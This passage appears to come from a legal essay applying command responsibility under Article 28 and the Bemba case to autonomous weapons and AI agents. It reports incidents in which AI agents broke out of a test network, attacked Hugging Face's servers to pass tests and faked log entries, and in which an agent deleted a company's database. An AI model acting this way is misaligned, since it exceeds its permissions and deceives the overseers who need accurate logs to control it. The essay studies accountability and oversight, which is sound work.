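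The point about common sense is now somewhat dated. Agents built on language models do apply general rules to cases that nobody described, and AISI relied on this when it gave its test agents no instruction to leave outsiders alone. That proved unsafe, but AISI was trusting its agents more as an officer trusts a trained soldier than as a gunner trusts a shell. Spadaro's legal argument still holds, because it rests on status, not ability. She quotes the lawyer Marco Sassòli, who says soldiers and weapons do not lie on a sliding scale, because a weapon, unlike a soldier, has no legal obligations, however capable it becomes.

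She also argues against the relationship on the ground that a commander cannot discipline a machine or hand it to a prosecutor. Since effective control means the ability to carry out a superior's duties, she concludes that a human cannot have effective control over a weapon in the doctrine's sense. This argument is less convincing, because the ICC's definition joins the duties with "or", and the colonel may well be able to prevent the attack by switching the weapon off. Buchan and Tsagourias also note that Article 28 includes a duty to "repress" crimes, which ICC judges have defined broadly enough to include restraining or holding back. On that reading, a commander who corrects or withdraws a faulty weapon has repressed its conduct, even without punishing anything.

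Spadaro's second objection is that a machine cannot commit the underlying crime. Superior responsibility arises only if a subordinate has committed a crime or is about to, and she argues that every element of that crime must be present. The war crime of attacking civilians, for example, requires that someone intentionally direct the attack at them. In her view, a machine cannot form the relevant intention, because the mental element of a crime implies that the actor deserves blame, and only humans can deserve blame.

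The same reasoning can protect people two levels above the machine. Suppose a sergeant operates the cyber weapon under the colonel's command. If the weapon's autonomy means that the sergeant neither intended the attack on the hospital nor knew it would happen, the sergeant has committed no war crime. The colonel then has no underlying crime to answer for, even though both are human and the colonel plainly commands the sergeant.

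### Buchan and Tsagourias's reply

Buchan and Tsagourias accept that the doctrine developed around relationships between humans, but argue that a cyber weapon's relationship to its commander is similar enough, because soldiers and weapons both operate within an organised system of command. The commander uses that system to plan operations, give orders, and monitor and correct what happens. Soldiers can make independent decisions within it and still be subordinates. The commander controls weapons by technical means instead of personal or institutional ones.

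They limit the doctrine in a way that is useful for specification errors. A weapon that departs from what its commander wanted has usually executed the order differently because it processed the information differently, rather than disobeyed. Its conduct stays within the framework of command, although the commander's actual degree of control may still be open to question. A "rogue" weapon that pursues its own goal outside that framework is beyond effective control, and the doctrine no longer applies. The colonel's weapon is clearly the first kind. The agents that attacked Hugging Face are harder to classify, because they pursued the goal OpenAI had set, a passing score, but by means they had registered as outside the task.

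They offer two ways to address the requirement of an underlying crime. The first is to say that a weapon can have the mental element. Under the Rome Statute, a person has knowledge if they are aware that a circumstance exists or that a result will normally follow, and a weapon can detect a circumstance and predict a result. The definition fits well if "awareness" means only detection. Spadaro thinks it means more, and this route would in any case miss most specification errors. For example, the colonel's weapon had detected military traffic, but nothing in its program registered that it was attacking a hospital.

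They prefer to say that the outward act is enough. Disabling a civilian hospital is wrongful in itself, and the mental element serves only to attribute the wrong to a moral agent. They give four reasons for this.

A commander's duties begin before anyone could prove a complete crime. He must step in when he suspects that a crime is coming, and he must investigate afterwards even if he doesn't know which soldiers were involved. These duties determine when he has to act, but a court that later convicts him must still find that a crime was committed or imminent. It can often infer from a massacre that the killers acted intentionally, without learning their names.

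Their second reason is that courts have applied the doctrine to every form of participation in crime, and to inchoate crimes such as attempts. This shows that the doctrine is flexible about the outward act, but it does not support dropping the mental element, since an attempt normally requires intent. Their third reason, that the doctrine punishes neglect of duty, does not explain why the *Halilović* judges referred to subordinates' crimes. Their argument therefore depends mostly on the remaining reason, an analogy with subordinates who have an excuse.

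### Does a machine resemble a soldier with an excuse?

Many legal systems distinguish a justification from an excuse. A soldier who kills a civilian in self-defence has a justification, so the killing was not wrongful and the commander had nothing to prevent. A soldier who kills civilians while severely mentally ill may have an excuse, which means the killing is still unlawful but the soldier does not deserve blame. Chantal Meloni, whose book on the doctrine both sides cite, holds that the commander of an excused soldier can still be guilty of failing to prevent the killing or refer it to the authorities, but not of failing to punish the soldier, who is not culpable. Buchan and Tsagourias infer that a commander can be held responsible for a wrongful act even when nobody is to blame for committing it, as would be the case with a machine's act.

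Spadaro objects that excuses are exceptional, whereas a machine always lacks the mental element. She is right about the difference, but rarity seems a poor reason to treat the cases differently. An armed group might consist largely of children too young for any court to punish, and it would be strange if their commander escaped liability because so many of his fighters had the same excuse.

A better reason to distinguish a machine from an excused subordinate is that the subordinate still acts intentionally. A soldier who shoots prisoners because an officer is holding a gun to his head knows they are prisoners and means to shoot them. Duress removes only the blame, whereas in the machine's case the intention is missing too.

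Buchan and Tsagourias's example of mental impairment blurs this distinction because impairment can either excuse a crime or remove the intention it requires. A soldier who knows he is shooting at civilians but cannot stop himself has an excuse for an intentional attack on civilians. A soldier so deluded that he takes them for enemy troops never intended to attack civilians, so an element of the crime is missing and his commander has no underlying crime to answer for, at least on that charge. The colonel's weapon is like the deluded soldier. The analogy therefore shows that a superior can be liable when the subordinate is blameless, but it does not show that a superior can be liable when the subordinate lacked the intention that makes the act a crime.

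In war, the outward act is also a poor guide to whether there was a crime. The law of war permits some attacks that foreseeably kill civilians, if the deaths are not excessive relative to the military advantage. A lawful strike, a technical fault and a murder can all leave the same ruined building, and often only the attacker's purpose and knowledge distinguish them. If the outward act were enough, a missile that hit a house because of a broken fin might count as having committed the underlying crime.

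Buchan and Tsagourias could reply that this would do little harm, because the prosecutor must still prove that the commander had the required knowledge and failed to take reasonable measures. A commander who had no reason to suspect the fin would be acquitted. That is a fair answer, and it shows that their version of the doctrine amounts to an offence of culpably failing to supervise a dangerous weapon, with conviction possible only if harm results. Such an offence may be justified, but it is hard to find in Article 28 as it stands.

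### Proposals to change the doctrine

Some writers accept that the present doctrine doesn't fit and would change it. Spadaro mentions that this could be done by amending the Rome Statute, concluding a new treaty, or revising military manuals and penal codes until customary law changes too.

Peter Margulies, in a 2017 book chapter, and Jain (2016), in *Autonomous weapons systems*, belong to this group. On Spadaro's account, both would change the doctrine to accommodate some forms of machine criminality. A weapon could then count as the subordinate, which alters the first element, and its conduct could count as the underlying crime, which alters the fourth. Margulies adds a duty of "dynamic diligence", under which commanders reassess a weapon repeatedly while it is in service instead of relying on a single check before release. The idea has had some influence on policy writing. CIS India's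 *Legal and Policy Implications of Autonomous Weapons Systems* presents it as a way forward and pairs it with "war torts", a scheme of compensation for wartime harms.

Scharf and Bazzy (2026), in *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes*, want judges to adapt the doctrine without a new treaty. They doubt that states would agree to one at present, and they report that some experts fear negotiations could reopen and weaken the Geneva Conventions. They write about decision-support systems, which recommend targets for humans to approve. Their main example is Lavender, an Israeli system that scored Palestinians from 1 to 100 for their similarity to Hamas operatives. According to the reports they cite, analysts often spent about twenty seconds on each target and mainly checked that the person was male, although up to 10% of the system's identifications were wrong.

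They propose three changes. Courts would treat such a system as a "digital subordinate", so a commander would have to see to its "training" (its design, testing and updating) and monitor it as he would soldiers. The duty to discipline would apply to the humans behind the system instead of the system itself. Developers, procurement officers and operators would also count as superiors, each as the de facto commander of some layer of the system.

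The third change is the boldest and goes further than even Buchan and Tsagourias do. They exclude manufacturers and developers from the doctrine because they have no effective control over the weapon in use and no link to the particular crimes, and suggest that other law, such as tort law, may apply instead. They make an exception for a programmer who shares control with the commander, for example by fixing in advance the scenarios to which the weapon responds while the commander relies on that programming without question. A developer who sold a general-purpose system two years earlier does not share control in this way.

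Scharf and Bazzy also largely leave unexplained what the underlying crime is. They accept that AI lacks intent and say that prosecutors should look for blameworthy humans. The analyst who approves a strike after twenty seconds is already a human subordinate. If the analyst has committed a war crime, a court can hold the analyst's superiors responsible under existing doctrine without treating the software as a subordinate. The difficult case is an analyst who honestly believed that the target was a fighter. Scharf and Bazzy suggest that this might be a reasonable mistake of fact, in which case the analyst may have committed no crime, and calling the software a subordinate would not supply one.

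They separately propose that courts treat such systems as "digital co-perpetrators" and convict humans as accessories when they knowingly contributed to a system likely to produce unlawful attacks. This bases liability on what the human knew and did, which seems more promising. But accessory liability also requires an underlying crime, so the same gap remains.

The Rome Statute also makes it harder for judges to adapt the doctrine, because Article 22 requires them to construe the definition of a crime strictly and forbids extending it by analogy. A prosecutor could argue that this rule covers definitions of crimes, such as attacking civilians, and leaves judges freer with rules like Article 28 about who is responsible for those crimes. Even so, a defence lawyer could easily reply that calling software *like* a subordinate is an analogy. Spadaro opposes reform by any route because she thinks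 that dropping the requirement of a subordinate's crime would bring in criminal negligence and make anyone in "putative control" of a weapon liable as its superior. That prediction seems exaggerated, because a reformed doctrine could still require real control and a failure to act.

### Crimes by the people who build and run the system

Spadaro's objections do not affect a superior's responsibility for human subordinates. Developers, programmers and operators can commit war crimes by means of an autonomous weapon, and a superior who knew or should have known and did nothing can be held responsible under the ordinary doctrine. If a programmer deliberately removes hospitals from the colonel's list of protected networks, and the head of the programming unit finds out but lets the weapon go into service, the subordinate is the programmer, who used the weapon to commit the crime.

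To attribute a war crime to the programmer, the prosecutor still has to prove more than intent. The law of war must have applied at the relevant time, and the programmer's conduct must have been connected with the armed conflict and have caused the crime. These conditions are difficult to meet if the programmer wrote the code in peacetime, possibly years before the attack. Programmers at a private contractor may also have no superior with effective control over them except their own managers.

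A specification error usually fails this test the first time, because nobody intended the result. Spadaro argues that this changes once the weapon has hit a hospital, because the sergeant and the colonel are then both on notice. If the sergeant uses the unchanged weapon again with the mental element the crime requires, the colonel can be liable for failing to prevent the crime. To avoid liability, the colonel may have to withdraw the weapon until it is reprogrammed.

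How much this helps depends on what the sergeant's crime requires. ICC judges generally require intent and knowledge, and have interpreted knowledge of a future event as virtual certainty that it will happen. If the weapon mistakes a hospital for a target on one mission in twenty, the sergeant who launches it again takes a serious risk but is far from virtually certain that it will hit a hospital. The equivalent offence under Additional Protocol I requires a "wilful" attack, which includes a reckless one according to the Red Cross's commentary. The sergeant might therefore be guilty under the Protocol but not under the ICC's standard, and the colonel's liability would depend on the sergeant's in either case.

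Lawyers can also use the doctrine to guide the design and use of weapons, even if no one is convicted. Matthew Miller's *Command Responsibility* (2021) treats it as a model for defining meaningful human control, and Spadaro thinks it helps clarify superiors' duties. Breaching such a duty is not always a crime. For example, those who plan an attack must take feasible precautions to spare civilians. Spadaro notes that failing to do so is not itself an international crime but can make the state responsible.

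### When a company's agent harms civilians in peacetime

A company cannot be in the colonel's position under Article 28 as it stands. The ICC tries only natural persons, and only for genocide, crimes against humanity, war crimes and aggression. None of the three incidents from 2026 is close to any of these crimes. Article 28 can therefore be applied to a company only by analogy, and the first difficulty with the analogy is the underlying crime.

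In many cases, what the agent did would not be a crime even if a human had done it. A PocketOS employee who deleted the database, mistakenly believing it was a test copy, would have made an expensive error but committed no crime. Nor would a secretary who turned away a student's requests because they looked unimportant have committed one. Buchan and Tsagourias's theory does not help here, because what the agent did is not the outward act of any offence.

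The Hugging Face attack is different, since a person who knowingly broke into another company's servers and copied its private code would be committing a crime in most countries. If the outward act alone were enough for an offence, a prosecutor could go on to ask what OpenAI's managers knew and did. If the mental element is also required, the prosecutor needs a human employee who had it. The evidence so far shows that staff rewarded the wrong behaviour and set impossible tasks, but not that anyone meant the agents to attack Hugging Face.

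Treating agents as subordinates would also have an awkward consequence in that attack. The agent that coordinated the others would look very much like their superior, since it could in practice direct and redirect them. But it has no legal duty to prevent crimes and cannot be tried for failing to do so. An investigator would have to pass over it and look for the first human above it, which is where the search would have started if the agents had counted as tools.

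Civil law has a similar threshold problem. Vicarious liability requires a wrong by the employee, much as a commander's liability requires a crime by the soldier, and in law an AI agent commits no wrong. Calling the agent a digital employee therefore raises the same objection as calling it a digital subordinate, unless legislators or judges decide to treat its conduct as a person's.

The idea in *Halilović* that a person in charge answers for their own failure to act is the part of the doctrine that transfers most easily. In civil law, this liability requires neither an underlying crime nor a subordinate. A victim can sue a company for carelessly supervising a dangerous tool, as they could sue the owner of a badly maintained crane, and the court need not decide whether the tool had, or could have, any intent. In place of the relationship requirement, the court asks the more practical question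 of who could limit, watch or stop the agent, and whether they did what could reasonably be expected of them.

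## Testing for control and for reasonable steps

The ICC's case against Jean-Pierre Bemba centred on whether he could have stopped his troops' crimes and whether he did enough to stop them. Bemba led the MLC, a Congolese rebel movement. From October 2002 to March 2003, its troops fought in the Central African Republic on the side of its president, and some of them murdered, raped and pillaged while Bemba commanded from across the border. The ICC convicted him as their commander in 2016, and its Appeals Chamber acquitted him in 2018. The trial judges explained in detail how to test for control, while the appeal depended largely on the steps he had taken.

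### Effective control in the Bemba trial

The trial judges held that effective control is the material ability to prevent, punish or refer crimes, and that even substantial influence over the troops is not enough. A formal appointment is neither necessary nor sufficient, and the number of officers between the commander and the soldiers does not matter. Several superiors can have effective control of the same troops at once. Bemba's lawyers had argued that his troops answered to the Central African authorities, and the judges replied that this would not rule out his own control.

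The judges listed ten factors that may indicate control, and treated them as evidence, not as a checklist. Six have a close counterpart for AI agents. A commander's power to issue orders corresponds to writing instructions, and his capacity to have them obeyed corresponds to how reliably the agent follows them. He can rearrange units, as a deployer can redistribute tasks among agents. He can send forces into battle and withdraw them, as an operator can start and stop a run. His control over weapons and communications equipment resembles control over an agent's passwords, tools and computing power, and his control over finances resembles control over its budget.

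Two factors have no counterpart for an AI agent, namely whether the commander represents the forces in negotiations and whether he represents the ideology they follow. The power to promote, replace, remove or discipline soldiers and to open investigations applies only in part, because a company can replace or investigate an agent but cannot promote or discipline it. The last factor, the commander's official position and actual tasks, applies unchanged because it describes the human in charge.

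Spadaro calls the list "largely anthropocentric", pointing to ideology, outside contacts, promotion and discipline. That seems overstated, since most of the factors concern practical power over what the forces do. The judges in Bemba's case relied on findings that he had the final say on decisions, controlled the movement's money, could set up inquiries and courts martial, and eventually ordered the troops home. A company could have all of these powers over its agents, except the power to set up courts martial.

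The judges also named signs that control is missing, including troops who disregard orders and a weak chain of command. Disobedience is weaker evidence of missing control when the subordinate is a machine. A general acts mainly through orders and may have no other way to stop soldiers who ignore him, whereas a company whose agent ignores an instruction can still cancel its passwords or switch off the computer it runs on. An investigator should therefore determine separately who had each means of control when it could have prevented the harm.

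| Lever | Developer | Deployer | Operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Chooses what to reward; can retrain the model | Can sometimes adapt the model, if the developer allows it | None |
| Permissions | Sets defaults and builds in safeguards | Provides passwords, tools and budget | Can approve or refuse actions, within the deployer's settings |
| Monitoring | Can monitor use on its own servers; often decides what the logs record | Can review runs and appoint supervisors | Watches the run |
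| Shutdown | Can withdraw a model it hosts | Can cancel the agent's access | Can stop the run |
| Access to weights | Holds them, and may release them | Has them only if the developer shares or releases them | Normally none |

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone with a copy can run the model and alter it. A developer that publishes the weights can no longer shut the model down, because it cannot recall the copies. From then on, it may have no more than the kind of influence that the trial judges considered insufficient. A developer that keeps the weights and runs the model on its own servers has much more control, although it may know little about what a particular customer's agent is doing.

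### Himmelreich's argument: controlling a risk

Matthias argued that nobody has enough control over a learning machine's actions to be responsible for them. Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, replies that a commander can be responsible for a particular harm without controlling it, because she controls whether anyone runs the risk of it. In his main example, a commander orders an autonomous drone to patrol a region and attack legitimate targets, and it bombs enemy soldiers who are trying to surrender.

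Himmelreich defines what he calls robust tracking control. On this definition, a person controls whether an outcome occurs if three conditions hold:

1. There is an order that she can give.
2. If she gave it, the outcome would occur in all relevantly similar situations.
3. If she did not give it, the outcome would not occur in any of them.

An "order" can be any description of a task that the machine can process. The commander does not control the bombing of these particular soldiers, because condition 2 fails. In a slightly different situation, the drone would have chosen another target or none. But she does control whether the drone goes out and bombs either some target or none. Himmelreich calls this broader outcome a probabilistic outcome. It occurs whenever she gives the order, and without the order no drone goes out.

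To show that this kind of control can matter, Himmelreich imagines a killer who operates a machine that kills one of two captives at random. The killer does not control which captive dies, but it would be absurd to excuse him for that reason. Because the killer has bad intentions and the drone's commander may not, Himmelreich adds the example of a mountain rescue leader who orders a dangerous rescue in which the climber and a ranger die. She has to answer for taking the risk, although she may not deserve blame.

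Three plausible claims cannot all be true: the commander does not control the particular bombing, responsibility requires control, and she is responsible for the particular bombing. Himmelreich rejects the last claim and instead holds her responsible for taking the risk. Others deny that responsibility requires control. Porter, for example, traces responsibility for the harm back to the earlier decision to delegate. On either view, the responsibility gap does not follow from lack of control alone.

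For some specification errors, Himmelreich's definition gives a stronger result than he needs. Suppose the research group head's agent reliably treats students' meeting requests as low priority, so that it would turn the student away every time with her instruction and would not without it. She then controls the particular harm, even though she never intended it, because none of the three conditions concerns what she meant by the instruction. If the agent behaves differently from run to run, she controls only the risk.

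The definition is also very permissive. "Some target or no target" covers everything the drone might do, so controlling that outcome just means controlling whether the drone takes off. By the same reasoning, anyone who starts a process controls a probabilistic outcome that includes its most improbable results. Himmelreich acknowledges that he has not settled how improbable a result can be and still count. Because control in this sense excludes few people, separating the responsible from the unlucky depends mostly on what they could have foreseen.

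Himmelreich also assumes that no two commanders control the same thing, which is rarely true of AI agents. When two departments would each have launched the same agent if the other had not, neither meets condition 3, because the harm would have happened anyway. He offers the conditions as sufficient for control, not as necessary, so he need not conclude that neither department is responsible. The ICC's approach handles such cases more easily because it allows several superiors at once.

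### Controlling a tool and controlling a person

Spadaro would say that none of this makes the drone's commander a superior. She holds that effective control means control over individuals, not over a tool. Meeting Himmelreich's three conditions would not change that, since a gunner can meet them with an artillery shell, which is a tool.

The two arguments don't really conflict, because Himmelreich explains why someone can be morally responsible for an outcome, while Spadaro explains whom Article 28 covers. Her distinction still leaves humans with control over autonomous weapons, which she says they can exercise throughout a weapon's life, from planning and development to deployment. That kind of control may be all that matters for a civil claim or a judgement about blame.

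She does mention one case in which control over the tool itself becomes doubtful, which is a swarm of machines that interact in pursuit of a common goal. The operator cannot steer the swarm directly and can only change how individual machines respond to one another and to their surroundings. The agents OpenAI was testing in July came to resemble a swarm once they found a way to exchange messages. OpenAI could still have stopped every run, but redirecting the group would have been much harder.

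### Meaningful human control

Diplomats and campaigners at the UN have long discussed whether the law should require "meaningful human control" over autonomous weapons. The United States objected that the term was ambiguous, and US policy refers instead to "appropriate levels of human judgment". Some governments might take meaningful control to mean that a human approves every shot, and others that the mission is well planned. Miller, a US Army lawyer, proposes in *Command Responsibility* to define it as the control a commander needs to exercise responsible command. This definition does not require control over every pull of a trigger, because no commander has that.

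On his account, designers must build an autonomous weapon so that commanders can understand what it can and cannot do and explain this to their forces, limit at least when and where it operates, and investigate why it did something unexpected.

How much further control a commander needs depends on the weapon and the surroundings. Miller imagines a weapon that hunts tanks and mistakes civilian vehicles for tanks slightly more often than a human would. On an empty road, limits on where and when it operates may be enough. Near a town, the commander may have to mark areas where the weapon must not fire, and inside the town a human may have to supervise it. If the enemy might jam the connection, the commander also needs to decide beforehand whether the weapon carries on or stops when it loses contact.

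The proposal suits AI agents because "where" can mean the systems an agent can reach. A password that works only in a test copy of a database is like an empty road. One weakness is that an agent may be able to change its own boundaries, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke out of their test network. If a limit exists only in the plan, a supervisor has less control than she believes.

Miller's requirement that unforeseen decisions can be investigated is the hardest to meet. He says that if investigators cannot find out why a weapon made such a decision, commanders will have to severely restrict its use or give it up. Few companies apply such a strict rule to software agents. Investigators can often establish what an agent did from its logs, but after the Hugging Face attack the logs were not fully reliable even for that.

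### Why the Appeals Chamber acquitted Bemba

Commanders who have control must use it to take all "necessary and reasonable" measures, which the trial judges defined as those appropriate for meeting the commander's obligations and within the commander's material power. Bemba had set up inquiries, held a court martial, warned his troops in a speech and written to the UN's representative. The judges found these measures inadequate and partly intended to protect the movement's image. They listed other measures he could have taken, including better training and supervision, genuine investigations, clearer orders, dismissals, and moving his troops away from civilians.

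On appeal, the ICC (2018) acquitted him by three votes to two, partly on the procedural ground that many of the criminal acts lay outside the charges, and partly because the majority found seven serious errors in how the trial judges had assessed his measures. The majority left other parts of his appeal undecided, as the ICC's *Non-Authoritative Summary of Appeal Judgment* (2018) explains, and so did not overturn the trial judges' account of effective control.

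The majority's main point was that commanders do not have to take every conceivable measure. They may weigh costs against benefits and choose the least disruptive measure, as long as they can reasonably expect it to prevent or repress the crimes. Judges must not work backwards from the crimes in hindsight. They must identify specific measures that were available at the time and that a reasonably diligent commander would have taken. The prosecution must also give notice of those measures. Bemba had not known that he would have to defend his failure to move troops away from civilians, and he said on appeal that doing so might have exposed them to friendly fire.

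The majority also thought that the trial judges had paid too little attention to his position as a "remote commander" with troops in a foreign country. His investigators had depended partly on local authorities for access and contacts. The court could blame him for a flaw in an independent inquiry only if it showed that the flaw was serious, that he knew of it, that someone could have corrected it, and that he had the authority to do so. A desire to protect the movement's reputation did not by itself make a measure inadequate.

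Critics thought this was too generous. Amnesty International, in *Remoteness in itself cannot serve as a defence to command responsibility*, pointed out that the trial judges had considered the distance and found that Bemba could act despite it. O'Sullivan (2022), in *New court, same division*, warns that allowing commanders to weigh costs and benefits could weaken the doctrine's power to deter senior leaders. That danger is real, but without some allowance for costs and benefits, a commander would be guilty whenever a judge could identify one more possible precaution.

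### Superiors who are far from events

Two of the majority judges, Van den Wyngaert and Morrison, described what the law expects of senior commanders in a separate opinion (ICC, 2018). The soldiers' immediate commander has the main duty to control them. A senior commander must make sure that the officers directly below him are competent, and must replace or support any who are not. He may rely on those who are competent, because no general can personally supervise thousands of soldiers.

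The head of an AI company could similarly argue that she can rely on a competent head of testing to supervise the tests, and that her own duty is mainly to choose that person well and respond to signs of trouble. This depends on somebody below her having taken on the duty to supervise. If an agent hands out work to other agents, as OpenAI's coordinator did, she cannot rely on that agent as she could on an officer. The lowest human in the chain then has to supervise all the agents below, and that person's superiors need to check that one person can realistically do so.

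Distance from the victim also need not limit control when the agent is software. Bemba was far from both his troops and their victims. OpenAI was far from Hugging Face, but it ran the agents on its own computers and needed no foreign government's help to inspect or stop them. Anthropic was more remote in the PocketOS case, since another company had built the agent and a customer was running it.

In the military, the person who uses a system may have had no say in how it balances one risk against another. Chris Jenks, a law professor writing in the Lieber Institute's *Responsible AI Symposium*, notes that others build those choices into the system before it reaches the commander. He discusses, as one option, holding those who test and acquire such weapons criminally liable if they could have limited a foreseeable danger but didn't. This would place responsibility with the people who had control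 over the risk, though it would need a clearer legal basis than Article 28 provides.

### Did the failure have to cause the crime?

Article 28 covers crimes committed "as a result of" the commander's failure to exercise control properly. The trial judges said that it would clearly be enough to show that the crimes would not have happened without that failure, but that the law requires less. They did not say how much less. One of them addressed the question in *Separate Opinion of Judge Sylvia Steiner* (Steiner, 2016), and Van den Wyngaert and Morrison describe her answer as a requirement that the failure increased the risk of the crimes.

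The appeal judges could not agree either. According to O'Sullivan, the two dissenters required a high probability that proper action would have prevented the crime, or at least changed how it happened. Judge Eboe-Osuji seemed to favour a significant contribution, meaning one that is more than negligible. Van den Wyngaert and Morrison rejected any causal requirement. They argued that a failure to report a crime cannot cause that crime, and that a commander who does nothing leaves the risk unchanged.

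The choice of test can change the result, as an invented example shows. Suppose that the chance of a crime is 30% if the commander does nothing and 10% if he exercises proper control, and that control never causes a crime that would not otherwise have happened. If he does nothing and a crime occurs, the chance that control would have prevented it is (30 − 10) / 30, or about 67%. That meets a test of more than a negligible contribution, and perhaps a test of high probability, but it falls well short of proof beyond reasonable doubt that control would have prevented the crime.

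Whether he *increased* the risk depends on the baseline. He left it at 30% compared with doing nothing, but tripled it compared with doing his duty. Since the law required him to act, the second comparison seems better, at least for the duty to prevent. Van den Wyngaert and Morrison are more convincing about the duty to report, which arises only after the crime.

Causation may be easier to prove with AI agents than with soldiers, because investigators can sometimes repeat an agent's task with one condition changed. No court could do that with Bemba's troops. In OpenAI's later tests, break-ins fell more than a hundredfold when the public products' standing prompt and tools were in place, which implies that these would have prevented at least 99% of the break-ins that happened without them. That figure does not transfer directly to the July attack, where hundreds of agents were helping one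 another.

### What can replace punishment

Commanders have separate duties to prevent crimes, to repress them and to refer them to the authorities. The trial judges held that a commander can be liable for failing in any one of these duties, so one who could have prevented a massacre is not excused by later punishing the killers. The duty to repress crimes includes punishing them, which requires at least taking steps towards a proper investigation.

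No one can punish a machine. Spadaro says that reprogramming or deactivating a weapon hardly serves any of the usual aims of punishment: retribution, deterrence, incapacitation and rehabilitation. She is right about retribution, and probably about deterrence. But switching off a dangerous agent incapacitates it, and retraining can do some of what rehabilitation is meant to do. The substitutes for punishment below serve its preventive aims without expressing blame.

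The first step is to suspend the agent, which stops the harm while people find out what happened. The suspension should cover every copy that could make the same mistake, because copies of a model share faults in a way that soldiers in a unit do not.

**Correction** may mean retraining the model, rewriting an instruction or narrowing a permission. Investigators should preserve the evidence before any such change. A deployer usually cannot retrain a model, but it can restrict the agent and send its logs to the developer. The Bemba trial judges described a similar limit on commanders. A commander without disciplinary power can still propose a sanction to a superior who has it, or pass the case to the judicial authority with whatever evidence he could find.

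**Reporting** brings in someone independent of the company. Miller argues that even if the first accident was unforeseeable, the commander must investigate it or refer it to people who can. A commander who keeps using the weapon without doing either may be criminally liable.

### Reporting duties with a deadline

Some laws now require AI companies to report serious incidents within a fixed time. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers of the largest models 15 days from discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets a 72-hour deadline.

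Article 28 sets no deadline, but its duty to refer is more demanding in other ways. The commander must refer the crime to an authority that can investigate and prosecute, and the trial judges said that a referral may not count if the authority is not functioning or is likely to investigate inadequately. Referral is meant to bring offenders to justice and prevent further crimes. An emergency services office can learn from an incident and warn others, but it does not prosecute people. A commander who fails to refer a crime can also be convicted of war crimes, while a company that misses a reporting deadline faces a civil penalty.

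The reporting laws suit specification errors better because they can apply even if nobody has committed a crime. But they cover only very serious incidents. SB 53 is concerned mainly with deaths, injuries and catastrophic harm. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The deletion of PocketOS's database fits none of these categories. The Hugging Face attack might fit the last one, because agents faked log entries, but only if the model was large enough for the law to cover. The duties also fall on developers, so a deployer or operator who sees an agent do something alarming may not have to tell anyone under either law.

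### PocketOS, party by party

PocketOS was both deployer and operator, and it had the most direct control over the agent because it could choose the task, restrict access and stop the run. Stopping the run was useless in practice because the deletion took nine seconds, so PocketOS's control has to be judged by what it could do beforehand. The obvious measure was to keep the powerful token away from the agent. This would have taken little effort and prevented the deletion, and it was possible even if Crane is right that Railway offered no narrower token. The measure easily passes the Appeals Chamber's test of being specific and available. Whether a reasonably careful company would have taken this step depends on what PocketOS had reason to know about the token. A recent backup stored elsewhere would not have prevented the deletion, but it would have spared customers much of the disruption.

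Cursor had partial control, because it built the agent and wrote its general rules. The trial judges in *Bemba* distinguished orders specifically meant to prevent crimes from routine ones, and Cursor's rule about destructive git commands looks more like a routine order. A technical block on deleting stored data without approval would have been a stronger measure than the rule. Cursor may have offered something like it, and nobody can say that Cursor failed to take a reasonable step without knowing which features PocketOS had switched on.

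Anthropic's training influenced how readily the model would guess. On the published evidence, the company had no part in this run and no realistic chance to intervene, so it does not meet the test for effective control over the agent's conduct that day. A court could still ask whether Anthropic had trained the model carefully.

Railway had no authority over the agent, but it could have prevented the loss by applying its dashboard's recovery period to commands as well. Outside criminal law, it makes more sense to test for control over the harm, because a test for control over the agent alone would exclude Railway.

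### Hugging Face, party by party

OpenAI had effective control by almost any standard. It trained the models, set the tasks, supplied the computers and could end the runs. The agents' disobedience does not change this, because OpenAI could shut them down without their cooperation. About four days passed between the start of the runs and the first break-in, so shutdown was a practical option if somebody was watching.

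Monitoring is therefore the strongest candidate for a reasonable step that OpenAI failed to take. Automated monitoring of the agents' reasoning would have interfered little with the test, and the agents discussed the attack openly enough in their messages for METR to reconstruct it afterwards. Using the standing prompt from public products would probably have made break-ins rarer, but it might also have hidden the abilities that OpenAI was trying to measure. Under the Appeals Chamber's approach, OpenAI could reasonably have preferred a less disruptive measure, provided that it took one it could expect to work. OpenAI could also have removed any impossible tasks that staff could identify in advance.

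OpenAI's later steps, such as restricting access to the research model and letting METR investigate, are good substitutes for punishment, but they cannot make up for an earlier failure to prevent the attack. The Appeals Chamber would not blame a commander for every shortcoming of an independent inquiry, but it recognised that he can be responsible for a deliberately narrow mandate. If OpenAI insisted on excluding the training from METR's inquiry, it is responsible for the resulting gap in the outside evidence.

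Neither ExploitGym's creators nor Hugging Face had effective control over the agents. The creators influenced the agents by including tasks that no one could solve as intended, but they could not direct or stop OpenAI's runs. Hugging Face could secure its own systems but had no power over the agents.

An investigator who found that OpenAI had control would still need to determine which individuals, if any, had it. The staff who chose the rewards may not be the people who launched the tests or could have stopped them. For each person, the investigator would need to establish what that person controlled between 7 and 13 July, and whom they were entitled to rely on for the rest.

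## Testing for knowledge

A manager at OpenAI may have had every power to stop the agents in July and no idea that they needed stopping. Whether ignorance excuses a superior depends on the standard of knowledge, and international criminal law has four. From the hardest for a prosecutor to meet to the easiest, they are:

1. **Actual knowledge.** The superior knew that subordinates had committed crimes or were about to. Every version of the doctrine includes this standard. Prosecutors can prove it from circumstantial evidence, according to a Yugoslavia tribunal judgment in the collection of the Case Matrix Network.
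2. **Conscious disregard.** The superior ignored information that clearly indicated the crimes. The Rome Statute applies this standard to civilian superiors.
3. **Reason to know.** The superior had information that put him on notice. The Yugoslavia and Rwanda tribunals used this standard. It goes back to Article 86 of Additional Protocol I, which the ICRC (the International Committee of the Red Cross) quotes as covering superiors who "had information which should have enabled them to conclude" that a breach was coming.
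4. **Should have known.** The superior did not know but, in the circumstances, ought to have. The Rome Statute applies this standard to military commanders. *Forms of responsibility in international criminal law* treats the different mental states for soldiers and civilians as the core of the Statute's two-track approach.

In 2001, the Yugoslavia tribunal's appeal judges settled the meaning of "reason to know", as distinct from the similar-sounding "should have known", in a case about the Čelebići prison camp in Bosnia. IRMCT's *Had reason to know standard*, a digest from the UN body that took over the tribunals' remaining work, reproduces the key paragraphs. A superior has reason to know if general information available to him puts him on notice of possible crimes. The information can be written or oral, and he need not have read it. But a superior does not commit a separate offence merely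 by failing to find things out.

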